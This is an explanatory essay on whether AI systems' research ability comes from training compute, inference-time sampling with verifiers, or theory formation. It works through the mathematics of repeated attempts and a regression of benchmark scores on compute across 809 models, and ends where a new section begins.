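# Where AI systems' research ability comes from: training compute, longer reasoning and theory formation

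## What counts as research ability, and what might produce it

Large language models are neural networks that learn to predict text. Systems built on them now prove open conjectures, find faster algorithms and propose hypotheses that laboratories later confirm. One explanation is that this ability comes from the computation used to train a model. Another is that it comes from the computation the model uses while working on a problem. Researchers also disagree about whether these systems can form new theories or succeed without doing so.

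A result from August 2026 shows how hard it is to separate the possible causes of research ability. The zeros of the Riemann zeta function carry detailed information about how the prime numbers are distributed, and the Riemann hypothesis is that all the relevant zeros lie on one vertical line. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, reported that an unreleased version of Claude had raised the proven minimum share of zeros on that line from 41.6% to 67.2%. (A proof of the whole hypothesis superseded this bound in November.) The model's first 650 ideas failed. It then spent a day and a half directing about 60 copies of itself, which ran programs and reviewed one another's work, and the successful argument combined earlier papers by several mathematicians. The staff member who set the task was not a mathematician and mostly sent encouragement. The result could have come from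 the training, the long run, the numerical checks, the decades of number theory in the earlier papers, or a new idea.

### The steps of research

Research involves choosing a question, forming a hypothesis or a concept, deriving consequences or searching through candidates, testing the results, and judging whether they are correct, new and worth having. In the zeta case, a human chose the question and the model answered a related one. The copies did the deriving and much of the testing. The model did part of the judging by searching the literature for earlier versions of its finding, and number theorists who read the paper did the rest.

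Philosophers have long distinguished between how an idea originates and how it is defended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* surveys the debate over this distinction between the "context of discovery" and the "context of justification". The distinction matters for AI because a system can be good at producing ideas but bad at justifying them, or the reverse. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* also describes a recurring gap between what AI can propose and what scientists have the resources to test. For example, a system can suggest drug molecules in bulk, but clinical trials take years.

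The same survey distinguishes three kinds of system: predictive models fitted to scientific data, a decades-old approach; assistants that help with reading, design and analysis; and autonomous systems that make discoveries with little guidance. The argument over where research ability comes from is mostly about the last two.

### Training compute

A neural network computes with parameters, which are numbers that are set during training. A language model reads and writes tokens, pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the predictions. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is a single addition or multiplication.

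A rule of thumb gives the total:

C = 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, explains the factor of six on its methods page, *Estimation*. Passing one token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change, takes about four more.

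Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only part of the network for any one token, and for these N counts only the active parameters. The chip company NVIDIA describes such a model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). It has 550 billion parameters, of which 55 billion are active, and NVIDIA trained it on 20 trillion tokens:

6 × (55 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10¹²) = 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Using all 550 billion parameters in the calculation would overestimate the compute by a factor of ten. The figure covers only the main training phase. It leaves out the reinforcement learning that followed and the training of more than ten specialised "teacher" models, whose skills NVIDIA then transferred to the final model. Most of the arithmetic ran in a coarse 4-bit number format, but Epoch AI counts an operation the same at any precision.

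For many leading models, the developers publish neither N nor D. Epoch AI then estimates training compute from the number of chips, the length of the run and an assumed utilisation, typically 30 to 50% of peak speed. It labels its least certain estimates, including GPT-4's, as accurate only to within a factor of about 31 in either direction. It infers some other figures from a model's benchmark scores, and warns analysts to exclude those when studying how scores depend on compute, because the reasoning would be circular.

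### Inference compute

Inference compute, or test-time compute, is the compute a trained model uses while working on a task. Inference requires only the forward pass, so each token takes about two operations per active parameter, or 1.1 × 10¹¹ FLOP for a model of Nemotron's size. The zeta run produced 31 million tokens of output, which would take about 3.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP on a model of that size, roughly one two-millionth of the training total. This estimate leaves out the text that the copies read and the extra compute needed for long documents. The comparison also understates how much compute inference takes overall, because a developer trains a model once but runs inference on every problem, including those that yield no result.

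More inference compute helps only if a model can use it. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. They do this by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training makes the kinds of text that earned a reward more likely. As *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains, the reward can depend on the intermediate steps or only on whether the final answer is correct. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, says that scaling inference compute is widespread among developers. The compute used for reinforcement learning counts as training compute, but its benefit appears when the finished model can write at length, so the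 effects of training and inference compute are hard to separate.

An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. The model issues a command, for example to run a script or fetch a paper. A program carries out the command and returns the result, and the model continues from there. Each copy in the zeta run worked this way.

Developers can spend inference compute in parallel or in series. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the definitions. In parallel sampling, a model π receives a prompt p and makes N attempts, each blind to the others. Attempt n consists of a thinking trace zₙ, drawn from π(· | p), and an answer yₙ, drawn from π(· | p, zₙ). A rule φ then picks the final answer,

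y* = φ(y₁, y₂, …, y_N),

for instance by majority vote. In sequential sampling, attempt n depends on the output of the attempts before it. *Chronos* (2026) includes under serial use both the repeated refinement of a draft and a single, longer chain of reasoning. Parallel attempts can all finish in the time of one, while serial work can build on a partial result. Agents mix the two freely.

Making a thousand parallel attempts at a problem is of little use if nobody can identify the good one. A verifier is anything that checks or scores a candidate result: a proof checker, a simulator, a test program, a laboratory assay, or a second model trained to grade answers. Some are far stricter than others, and few sciences outside mathematics have one like a proof checker. The mathematician Levent Alpöge released the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude, as about 17 million lines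 of Lean, a programming language for proofs. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that he ran all 175,187 files through Lean's kernel, the core program that accepts or rejects each step. He also ran everything the theorems depend on through a second kernel with independently written code. Both accepted the proof, and neither check required a person to follow the argument.

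### Theory formation

Theory formation means introducing new concepts or premises that explain observations. Two less ambitious activities can look very similar from the outside, and the history of physics has clear examples of all three.

If a table lists the planets' distances from the Sun and their orbital periods, a smooth curve through the points will give a fair guess for an unlisted planet somewhere in the middle, but nothing more. Kepler found in the same table that the square of the orbital period is proportional to the cube of the distance. Mars is 1.524 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. The cube of 1.524 is 3.54, and the square root of that is 1.88, the length of the Martian year in Earth years. Kepler's law relates two quantities already in the table, whereas Newton introduced something the table didn't record, a force by which every mass attracts every other. Kepler's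 law follows from this force, and so do the tides and the path of a cannonball, which the table doesn't cover.

In 1900, Planck's work on the radiation of hot bodies went from fitting a curve to forming a theory within weeks. In his Nobel lecture, *The Genesis and Present State of Development of the Quantum Theory*, Planck (1920) recalled joining an expression that worked at small energies to another that worked at large ones. The result matched the measurements, but he was dissatisfied because it was only "an interpolation formula found by happy guesswork". He then looked for a physical meaning in Boltzmann's link between entropy and probability. To derive the formula that way, he had to treat energy as if it came in discrete packets, though even then he did not see the packets as a new hypothesis about nature. The formula was the same with or without the theory, so a correct formula from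 an AI system doesn't show whether the system fitted a curve or formed a theory. To find out, one has to ask what else follows from the ideas behind the formula.

Abduction is philosophers' term for the step from a surprising observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. People can disagree about whether a piece of work contains such a step. According to Anthropic, the zeta result combined known lines of research, which makes it more like Kepler's work than Newton's. But Anthropic also says that one decision, to treat a whole space of functions together, was in some sense the step that made the conclusion possible. Readers could see that decision as a new idea or as a lucky find in a long search.

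Theory formation and compute are also different kinds of explanation, because compute is an input that developers buy and theory formation is something a system may do with it. If enough training produced a system that forms theories, both explanations of its research ability would be true.

### Other inputs that change at the same time

Other inputs usually improve as training compute grows. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and reports that hardware performance, software efficiency and investment have risen too. Better algorithms get more out of each operation, so analysts use the term effective compute for training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. Training data also changes. NVIDIA, for example, added a large set of synthetic questions, modelled on the training portions of public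 test sets, to Nemotron's training text. Such additions can change a score with hardly any change in compute. A newer model is also likely to have better tools and stricter verifiers than its predecessor.

Human guidance is the hardest of these inputs to measure. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites *Quanta Magazine*'s contrast between Alpöge's months of expert work with Claude and the 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. Counting theorems would not capture this difference in guidance.

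### What "accounts for" can mean

The claim that training compute accounts for research ability can be read in at least three ways. It can be about how much of the variance in results across some set of systems goes with differences in training compute. It can be about how much results would change if a developer changed only training compute. Or it can be about whether training compute was necessary to get any results at all.

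These differ when causes work together. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974), the geneticist Richard Lewontin gives the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it is absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. Scientists in this position often use the analysis of variance, but Lewontin objects that it answers a different question, one whose answer depends on which cases are in the sample.

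For example, suppose a system's score is its training factor multiplied by its inference factor, and two evaluators each test four systems, one for each combination of two training levels and two inference levels.

| | Training factor | Inference factor | Scores | Variance due to training | Variance due to inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator A | 1 or 9 | 2 or 3 | 2, 3, 18, 27 | 91% | 6% |
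| Evaluator B | 2 or 3 | 1 or 9 | 2, 3, 18, 27 | 6% | 91% |

The remaining 4% or so comes from the interaction between the two. The rule and the scores are the same, but the evaluators reach opposite conclusions because A's systems differ mainly in training and B's mainly in inference. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum and removes the interaction, but A would still credit training with about 97%.

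Interventions have a similar problem. Raising the inference factor from 1 to 3 adds 2 points to a system whose training factor is 1, and 18 points to one whose training factor is 9, so an experiment on one model measures the effect only for that model. The losses from removing each cause also need not add up to 100%. If both factors rise from 1 to 3, the score goes from 1 to 9. Undoing either improvement brings it back to 3, a loss of two thirds, so the two losses add up to 133%. This is well known in epidemiology. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* notes that the fractions of a disease attributable to several exposures can add up to more than 100%. Subtracting one cause's share from 100% therefore doesn't give the share due to everything else. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* describes how some writers took an attributable fraction of about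 25% for the major breast cancer risk factors to imply that the other 75% was not understood. It would be the same mistake to infer from "compute explains 70%" that theory formation explains 30%.

Variance shares are still useful. *The causes of variation in learning and behavior* argues that an experiment on cholesterol can show that it blocks arteries without showing how much it contributes to the differences between real people. Likewise, someone who wants to know why this year's models outperform last year's needs to know how much each input changed. Knowing only that an input is necessary helps less, because inputs such as electricity are necessary too.

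### The kinds of evidence

Mathematical models of repeated attempts give exact results under assumptions such as independent attempts and a verifier that never errs, but they can't establish whether real research problems meet those assumptions. Statistical comparisons of hundreds of models estimate how much each factor contributes to the variation among existing models, while algorithms and data are also changing. Experiments that fix the model and vary its inference budget come closest to isolating one input, but they need tasks that someone can score. Systems that search or update their own weights while working on a single problem also need such tasks.

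To test theory formation, researchers can build invented worlds whose laws appear in no book, or train a model only on text from before a known discovery and see how close it comes to making that discovery. Success in either test is hard to attribute to copying. It is harder to interpret a failure by the model trained on old text, because the model may simply be too small. Discovery programs that predate language models offer another comparison, since they searched for laws without being trained on physics texts.

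Case reports show that a result is possible and list what went into it. They rarely include a comparison run with one ingredient removed, and most failures go unpublished. Surveys record what scientists notice in their own work, which may not match what happened. In blind judgements, experts rate ideas without knowing whether a person or a machine proposed them. This prevents the machine's reputation from affecting the rating, but an idea that reads well can still fail in the laboratory.

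## How repeated attempts and checking turn computation into results: the mathematics

Suppose a model solves a given problem on a fraction p of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, each one fails with probability 1 − p, and all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.001, the chance that all k = 1,000 attempts fail is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. With 3,000 attempts, it rises to about 95%. The first success takes 1/p attempts on average.

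In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) let models make up to 10,000 attempts per problem and measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt. On programming-contest problems, the coverage of Gemma-2B, a small Google model, rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. On a set of real software bugs, another model's coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%.

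### Why the gains follow a power law

On any one problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially, because each attempt multiplies it by 1 − p, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Over a whole set of problems, Brown and colleagues found much slower progress, which a power law could often describe. In *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, Levi (2024) derived such a law from assumptions about memorisation. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) gave a more general explanation based on how p varies between problems. Once the easy problems are solved, the hardest ones account for most of the remaining failures.

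Take a set of problems whose values of p spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average share still unsolved after k attempts is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1),

which is 9% after ten attempts and 1% after a hundred. If every problem had p = 0.5, the same average, ten attempts would leave only 0.1% unsolved. With the even spread, most of the problems left after k attempts are ones where p is around 1/k or less, and each tenfold increase in attempts clears only the next layer.

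In general, suppose the density of problems near p = 0 is c × p^(b−1), for some constants c and b. For large k, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), and *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) uses the substitution z = kp to get

unsolved share ≈ c × Γ(b) × k^(−b),

where Γ(b) is a number that depends only on b. The even spread is the case b = 1. A smaller b means more problems that are nearly impossible for the model. With b = 0.3, halving the unsolved share takes ten times as many attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, under mild conditions: a power law in k implies this pile-up of problems near zero.

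An average success rate is therefore a poor guide to what repetition will achieve. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that putting the average p into the simple formula always overstates coverage when p varies between problems. In an example from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), a model solves competition mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. The simple formula predicts 96% coverage after ten attempts, but the measured rates for individual problems give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

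### Imperfect checking

Coverage counts a problem as solved even if nobody can tell which attempt was right. Now let a verifier accept every right answer and also a fraction f of the wrong ones, its false-positive rate. Out of all attempts, a fraction p is right and accepted, and a fraction (1 − p)f is wrong and accepted. The share of accepted answers that are right is

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

For p = 0.001 and f = 0.01, the share is about 9%. The formula doesn't include the number of attempts, so making more attempts doesn't raise the share.

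Iyengar derives the chance of ending up with a right answer if the system submits one accepted answer at random. It is the share above multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)^k, where s = p + (1 − p)f is the chance that the verifier accepts any given attempt. For p = 0.001:

| Attempts | No wrong answers accepted | 1 in 10,000 accepted | 1 in 100 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 6.1% |
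| 1,000 | 63% | 61% | 9.1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 91% | 9.1% |

The verifier's errors hardly matter with few attempts but determine the outcome as attempts increase. For most accepted answers to be right, the rate at which the verifier accepts wrong answers, f, has to be below roughly p, the chance that an attempt is right. The verifier must therefore be stricter when right answers are rarer. Rejecting right answers does less harm. A verifier that rejects half of them but never accepts a wrong one about doubles the number of attempts needed. Proof checkers suit repeated sampling well because they almost never accept a wrong proof.

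Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed how the ceiling affects weak models. They had models write short programs, used a benchmark's standard tests as the verifier, and then checked the accepted programs with a much larger set of hidden tests. Weaker models' accepted programs failed the hidden tests more often. If a strong model's single attempts are right more often than a weak model's accepted answers, the weak model can't catch up, however many attempts it makes. They also assigned a penalty to each wrong submission. When the penalty was four times the benefit of a right answer, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even ignoring the cost of computation. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and accepted programs for the remaining hard tasks were more likely to be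 wrong.

Iyengar reports an apparently opposite result on one of the same benchmarks, where f rises with a model's ability, from 1.5% for a weak model to 31% for GPT-4o. A strong model's mistakes are more plausible but less frequent. If the strong model is right 90% of the time and the weak one 10%, 3% of the strong model's accepted answers are wrong, compared with 12% of the weak model's. Improving the model therefore raises the ceiling even though the verifier catches a smaller share of its errors.

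Some of the budget can go to better checking instead. Two independent checks that each let through 1% of wrong answers together let through 0.01%, which would move a system from the last column of the table to the one before it. But real checks miss some of the same errors. Iyengar found that at least six of eight language-model judges accepted a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of using one accepted wrong answers 5% more often and right answers only 3% more often, so it did not help. On graduate-level science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less, and nine judgements added almost 5 percentage points when there were 64 candidates. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a method that breaks a mathematical solution into ever smaller pieces and looks for errors in each. The method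 caught more wrong solutions as the pieces got smaller, until the gains levelled off.

Without a verifier, a system can vote by choosing the most common answer among its attempts. When one of Brown and colleagues' models went from 100 to 10,000 attempts at mathematics problems, its coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. But accuracy rose by only about one point at most, from 40.5% to 41.4%, when the answer was chosen by voting or by a model trained to score answers. Bay and Yearick explain that voting converges on the model's most common answer, whether or not it is right, so a new idea that appears once in a thousand attempts would lose the vote.

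### One long attempt or many short ones

So far p has been fixed, but a longer attempt can change it because later steps can use earlier results. Language models pass each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps they can carry out before writing anything down. Writing out intermediate results removes this limit. *On the Complexity of Determinations* (2026) reviews proofs that doing so lets fixed-depth networks solve problems that would otherwise need more depth.

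In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) describe a task where the difference between one long attempt and many short ones is extreme. A network gets a shuffled list of links that form two separate paths, and has to determine which of two endpoints lies on the same path as a starting point. They model its reasoning as a series of lookups, each revealing one point's neighbours. On paths of length 100, 99 lookups always give the answer, while 49 or fewer do no better than a coin toss. In a second family of graphs, with many forks, the number of short attempts needed to replace a long one grows exponentially with the number of forks. Both theorems depend on the lookup model, which they support only with heuristic arguments. They prove a weaker separation for transformers themselves, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory. In their experiments with reasoning models,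 voting over many attempts was also ineffective when the attempts were below a minimum length.

Serial work doesn't always help. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* reports that independent attempts beat repeated re-answering on contest mathematics and programming. Models that saw their own earlier answers reasoned less and changed their answers little. One model twice gave the same wrong answer, 147, to a problem whose answer is 735. Adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code to the prompt did no harm, so re-answering probably did worse because the attempts lost variety, not because the prompt was longer. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) argues that getting stuck like this is common across serial methods.

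The two findings are compatible because each step in the path problem reveals something the next step needs, whereas an instruction to answer again adds no information. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) supports this reading. On long tasks where each step builds on the last, voting over short answers did much worse than written reasoning that used the same number of tokens.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, give a simple rule for when revising an answer pays. If a revision repairs a wrong answer with probability r and spoils a right one with probability d, accuracy changes by

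(1 − p)r − pd,

which is positive when p < r/(r + d). At p = 0.001, revision pays even if it is 900 times as likely to spoil a right answer as to repair a wrong one, since there are so few right answers to spoil. The gain can never exceed r, however, and r may be tiny on a hard research problem.

### What training changes

Extra attempts help only with the problem at hand, while a training run changes p on every problem at once. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) relates the success rate to training compute C by

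p = exp(−A / C^α),

where A and α are constants fitted to benchmark scores. *DecompRL* (2026) uses −log p as a measure of a problem's difficulty. In those terms, a given increase in training compute divides difficulty by a fixed factor. If it halves the difficulty, a success rate of one in four becomes one in two, and one in a million becomes one in a thousand. Training would then save the most attempts on the hardest problems.

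Brown and colleagues' curves suggest a less dramatic effect, in which a better model multiplies every small p by the same factor. Plotted against the logarithm of the number of attempts, the coverage curves of models from one family had similar shapes and differed mainly in their horizontal position, as one would expect if this were true. An improvement that turns one in four into one in two would then turn one in a million into only one in 500,000. Both descriptions come from benchmarks, so applying either to a single research problem is an extrapolation. Whether more training will bring very rare ideas within reach depends heavily on which description is right.

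*Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) exactly solves a simplified case in which a linear model is trained on noisy examples of varying difficulty. More training data makes the failure curve steeper, raising the exponent b, until b reaches a limit set by the problems. Levi advises training until b is near that limit, then using the rest of the budget for attempts.

### When p is practically zero

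For a model the size of NVIDIA's Nemotron, an attempt of 10,000 tokens takes about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. A developer who used as much compute on one problem as on the model's main training run could make about six billion attempts. If each attempt had a probability p = 10⁻⁹ of producing the right idea, and a verifier could recognise it, the developer would almost certainly find it. If p were 10⁻¹², the chance of success would be 0.6%.

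Language models rarely give any text a probability of exactly zero, so with unlimited attempts they would eventually write almost any text. In *NOVA*, Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026) therefore work with "effective support", the set of results a system has a non-negligible chance of generating within its budget. They study systems that generate candidates, keep those a verifier accepts, and retrain on them. If retraining never gives probability to results that had none, the system can't find anything outside its initial set. It can also lose results from that set, because repeated reward for early finds makes the alternatives exponentially less likely. Anchoring each update to the original model prevents this loss but doesn't enlarge the set.

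In the dispute about new theories, people who think language models can't form them are claiming that, for a theory absent from the training data, p is too small for any realistic budget. People who credit training compute expect p to rise with further training. Repeated failures can show that p is probably below some value, but not how far below. For example, the Pythia models, an older open family, solved none of Brown and colleagues' programming-contest problems in 10,000 attempts at each. For any one problem, that makes a p above about 0.03% unlikely, but p could still be 10⁻⁵, in which case a larger budget would be enough, or 10⁻⁵⁰, which is too small for any budget.

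### A long chain of ordinary steps

A model that can check its work at each step can reach results that its success probability p on a single attempt would seem to rule out. Suppose a theory takes 30 ordinary steps, and the model gets each one right one time in ten. The chance of getting all 30 right in one go is 10⁻³⁰, so finding the theory by repeating the whole attempt would take far more tries than anyone could run. But if the model can check each step before taking the next, it needs ten tries per step on average, or 300 in all.

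The formula for repeated attempts still holds despite this objection, but p must now be the probability that the whole procedure succeeds, including its tools and intermediate checks. A tiny probability of writing the theory down in response to a question doesn't show that a long investigation is also very unlikely to reach it. This weakens any argument that a theory is out of reach simply because it is unlike the training data.

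The objection depends on the checks, however, because without them the long chain still succeeds only once in 10³⁰ attempts. Much of the selection of the theory comes from the checks, so whatever supplies them deserves some of the credit. Planck had such a check in 1900, when he could test a derivation against a formula that already matched the measurements. Intermediate checks will tend to reject an early step that looks wrong until the rest of the theory is in place.

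Someone also has to break the problem into steps. *DecompRL* describes training a model to split programming problems into modules. Leaving out training on writing the modules did not hurt the results, which suggests that the hard part was choosing the split. Avestimehr and colleagues list composition, mutation, broader exploration and human guidance as ways to widen a system's range. The disagreement is then about whether new theories break down into steps that a model can propose and that can be checked.

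### Where the assumptions fail

Separate attempts by one model at the same prompt are independent by construction, but different models tend to fail on the same problems. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between two models' success rates across mathematics problems. Mixing the two models gained 1.6 percentage points, compared with the 5 it would have gained if their failures had been independent. In a separate benchmark of 500 software issues, 26 went unsolved by all 175 systems that had tried them. Agents that read each other's work aren't independent either, which can help when they share partial results but can also spread mistakes.

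The value of p also falls during research, because new discoveries become rarer as a system uses up the easy ones. Avestimehr and colleagues point out that, if the false-positive rate stays constant, a growing share of the accepted results are then wrong. If one candidate in a hundred is a new and valid result, about half of the results accepted by a verifier with f = 0.01 are good. If one in 10,000 is, the share drops to 1%. Later discoveries also take more computation. When the probabilities of the remaining discoveries fall off as a power law with exponent α > 1, the computation needed for D distinct discoveries grows as D^α, so for α = 2 twice as many discoveries take four times the computation.

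The assumption that checking is cheap fails most often outside mathematics and programming. If generating a candidate costs g, checking it costs v, and each candidate succeeds with probability p, the expected cost of the first success is (g + v)/p. With p = 0.001 and a laboratory test that costs $100, that is at least $100,000, even if generating candidates is free. Screening candidates with a cheaper test first can reduce the total, but the calculation must then include that test's errors. Checking can be unreliable even in theoretical work. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of using AI agents for economic theory, warns that if the model proposing a result and the model attacking it share a flawed lemma, the flaw would go undetected. Yang and colleagues also note that an agent's actions can change its environment, so it can't always discard a failed attempt and start again from the same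 place.

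## Training compute: statistical comparisons of hundreds of models

The formulas for repeated attempts take p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, as given. To find out how training changes p, researchers compare models trained with different amounts of compute. Much of the argument that compute accounts for AI systems' abilities relies on these comparisons.

### The early scaling laws

The first comparisons measured how well models predict text. For a passage of T tokens x₁, …, x_T, a model's loss is

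loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln P(x_t | earlier tokens),

where P is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that loss falls as a power law when developers increase compute, parameters or data, as long as the other inputs don't hold the model back. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula with separate terms for parameters (N) and training tokens (D):

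loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" predicts a model's loss with a formula in which E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data became. The paper concludes that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they used. Its 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher with about the same training compute because it was trained on more than four times as much text.

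Developers can use these laws to forecast the loss of a large training run from a series of small ones, but not to forecast research ability. Loss is an average over all tokens, and very few tokens in ordinary text depend on working out the next step of a proof, so the loss on those few could change a lot while the average falls only slightly.

### A regression on 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured performance by exam scores instead of loss. They collected training compute and MMLU-Pro results for 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025, most of them open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters. MMLU-Pro is a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and they corrected the scores for random guessing.

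They worked in log-odds, ln(y/(1 − y)), where y is the score as a fraction. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has log-odds of 1, and 88% has log-odds of 2. Their equation is

log-odds = β₀ + β × log₁₀(C) + period effect + developer effect + residual.

C is training compute, calculated with the 6 × N × D rule. The period effect captures field-wide improvements in methods, and the developer effect captures a company's lasting advantage, the "secret sauce" of the title. The residual is the remaining difference in performance between models with the same compute, period and developer.

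The estimate of β was 0.79, so ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to raise a score from 50% to 69%. Models from the last period (mid-2024 to early 2025) scored 0.69 log-odds higher than models from the first (late 2022 to late 2023) with the same compute and developer. This shared progress had the same effect as using 7.5 times as much compute (10^(0.69/0.79) ≈ 7.5).

Mertens and colleagues then compared the best model in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, while training compute rose about 5,000-fold, or 3.7 factors of ten. At 0.79 log-odds per tenfold increase, compute contributes 3.7 × 0.79 = 2.9 log-odds.

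| Source of the gain | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| 5,000 times the compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress, worth 7.5 times the compute | +0.7 |
| Developer: OpenAI instead of Meta | +0.3 |
| Effects specific to the two models | −1.3 |
| Total, with rounding | +2.5 |

By this estimate, the extra compute alone would have raised Llama 2 70B's score to about 89%, higher than GPT-4.5's actual score. Shared progress alone would have raised it to a little over 46%. The negative entry means that GPT-4.5 scored lower for its compute than OpenAI's models typically do, while Llama 2 70B scored higher for its compute than Meta's typically do.

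Mertens and colleagues also divide up each model's score, as well as the gain between the models, and report that compute's share rose from 77% to 88%. These percentages are less robust than the table's figures because they depend on the level from which one starts counting compute. The published coefficients reproduce both percentages if one starts from about 10¹⁸ FLOP, near the bottom of the sample's range. Starting from 10²¹ FLOP would give about 62% and 84%. The 2.9 log-odds in the table do not depend on the starting point.

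### Compute's share across all the models

Across all 809 models, compute explained only 32% of the variation in log-odds. Mertens and colleagues got this figure from a Shapley decomposition, which adds the factors to the regression in every possible order and averages what each one contributes. For example, if compute alone explained 40% of the variation, release period alone 10%, and the two together 45%, compute would contribute 40 points when added first and 35 when added second, for an average of 37.5. Release period would average 7.5. The method splits the 5-point overlap evenly, even if only one of the factors is responsible for it.

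The share of variation explained by compute rose to 45% when the sample included only ten major developers. Depending on the sample, company effects explained 14 to 34% and shared progress explained 3 to 10%. In the full sample, 47% of the variation remained unexplained.

The gap between 32% and 88% is an example of Lewontin's problem, in which the answer depends on which cases are in the sample. Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5 differ greatly in compute, so compute accounts for most of the difference between them. The full sample contains many models with similar compute, and a large number are adapted versions of the same base model. Mertens and colleagues usually had to give these versions the base model's token count, so compute can't explain any difference between them in the regression.

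Even among models from one developer, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute as one at the 90th percentile to get the same exam score. That gap equals about 1.3 log-odds, or the difference between scoring 50% and 78%. Efficiency also varied between companies. DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently.

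Efficiency mattered most for small models. In early 2023, the smallest model from a major developer to score above 15% was Google's Flan UL2, trained with about 10²³·¹ FLOP. NVIDIA's Minitron 4B later passed 15% with 10²¹·⁴ FLOP, a 50-fold reduction. The reduction is nearly 8,000-fold if small developers are included. Some of this saving may come from how compute is counted, because NVIDIA made Minitron by cutting down and retraining a larger model, and counting only Minitron's own training leaves out the compute used to train the larger one.

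### How firm the frontier result is

The compute figures for the largest proprietary models are estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai. If the estimate for GPT-4.5 is too high, the regression will credit compute with too much and make up the difference with a negative model effect, which is the pattern in the table. Mertens and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without these models. DeepSeek V3 became the last period's best model, with 80 times Llama 2's compute and a score of 73.2%. Compute contributed 1.5 log-odds of a gain that works out at 1.8, so it was still the largest factor. (The other entries in their table for this comparison don't add up to its total.)

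The slope is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval around 0.79 runs from roughly 0.4 to 1.2, so the 2.9 log-odds for compute could be anything from 1.5 to 4.3. Among the 61 larger models from major developers, the estimated slope was only 0.47. With that slope, 5,000 times the compute adds 1.7 log-odds. Compute is still the largest single contributor, but it accounts for about two thirds of the actual gain instead of all of it, and shared progress has the same effect as about 50 times the compute instead of 7.5.

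The 5,000-fold figure also overstates how fast the frontier moved. Epoch AI's growth rate of fivefold a year implies only a 13-fold increase over the 19 months between the two models. Llama 2 70B was the best model in the sample at the time, but OpenAI had released the stronger GPT-4 four months earlier, so part of the 5,000-fold figure reflects the difference between a mid-sized open model and the largest closed one.

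### From exam scores to research

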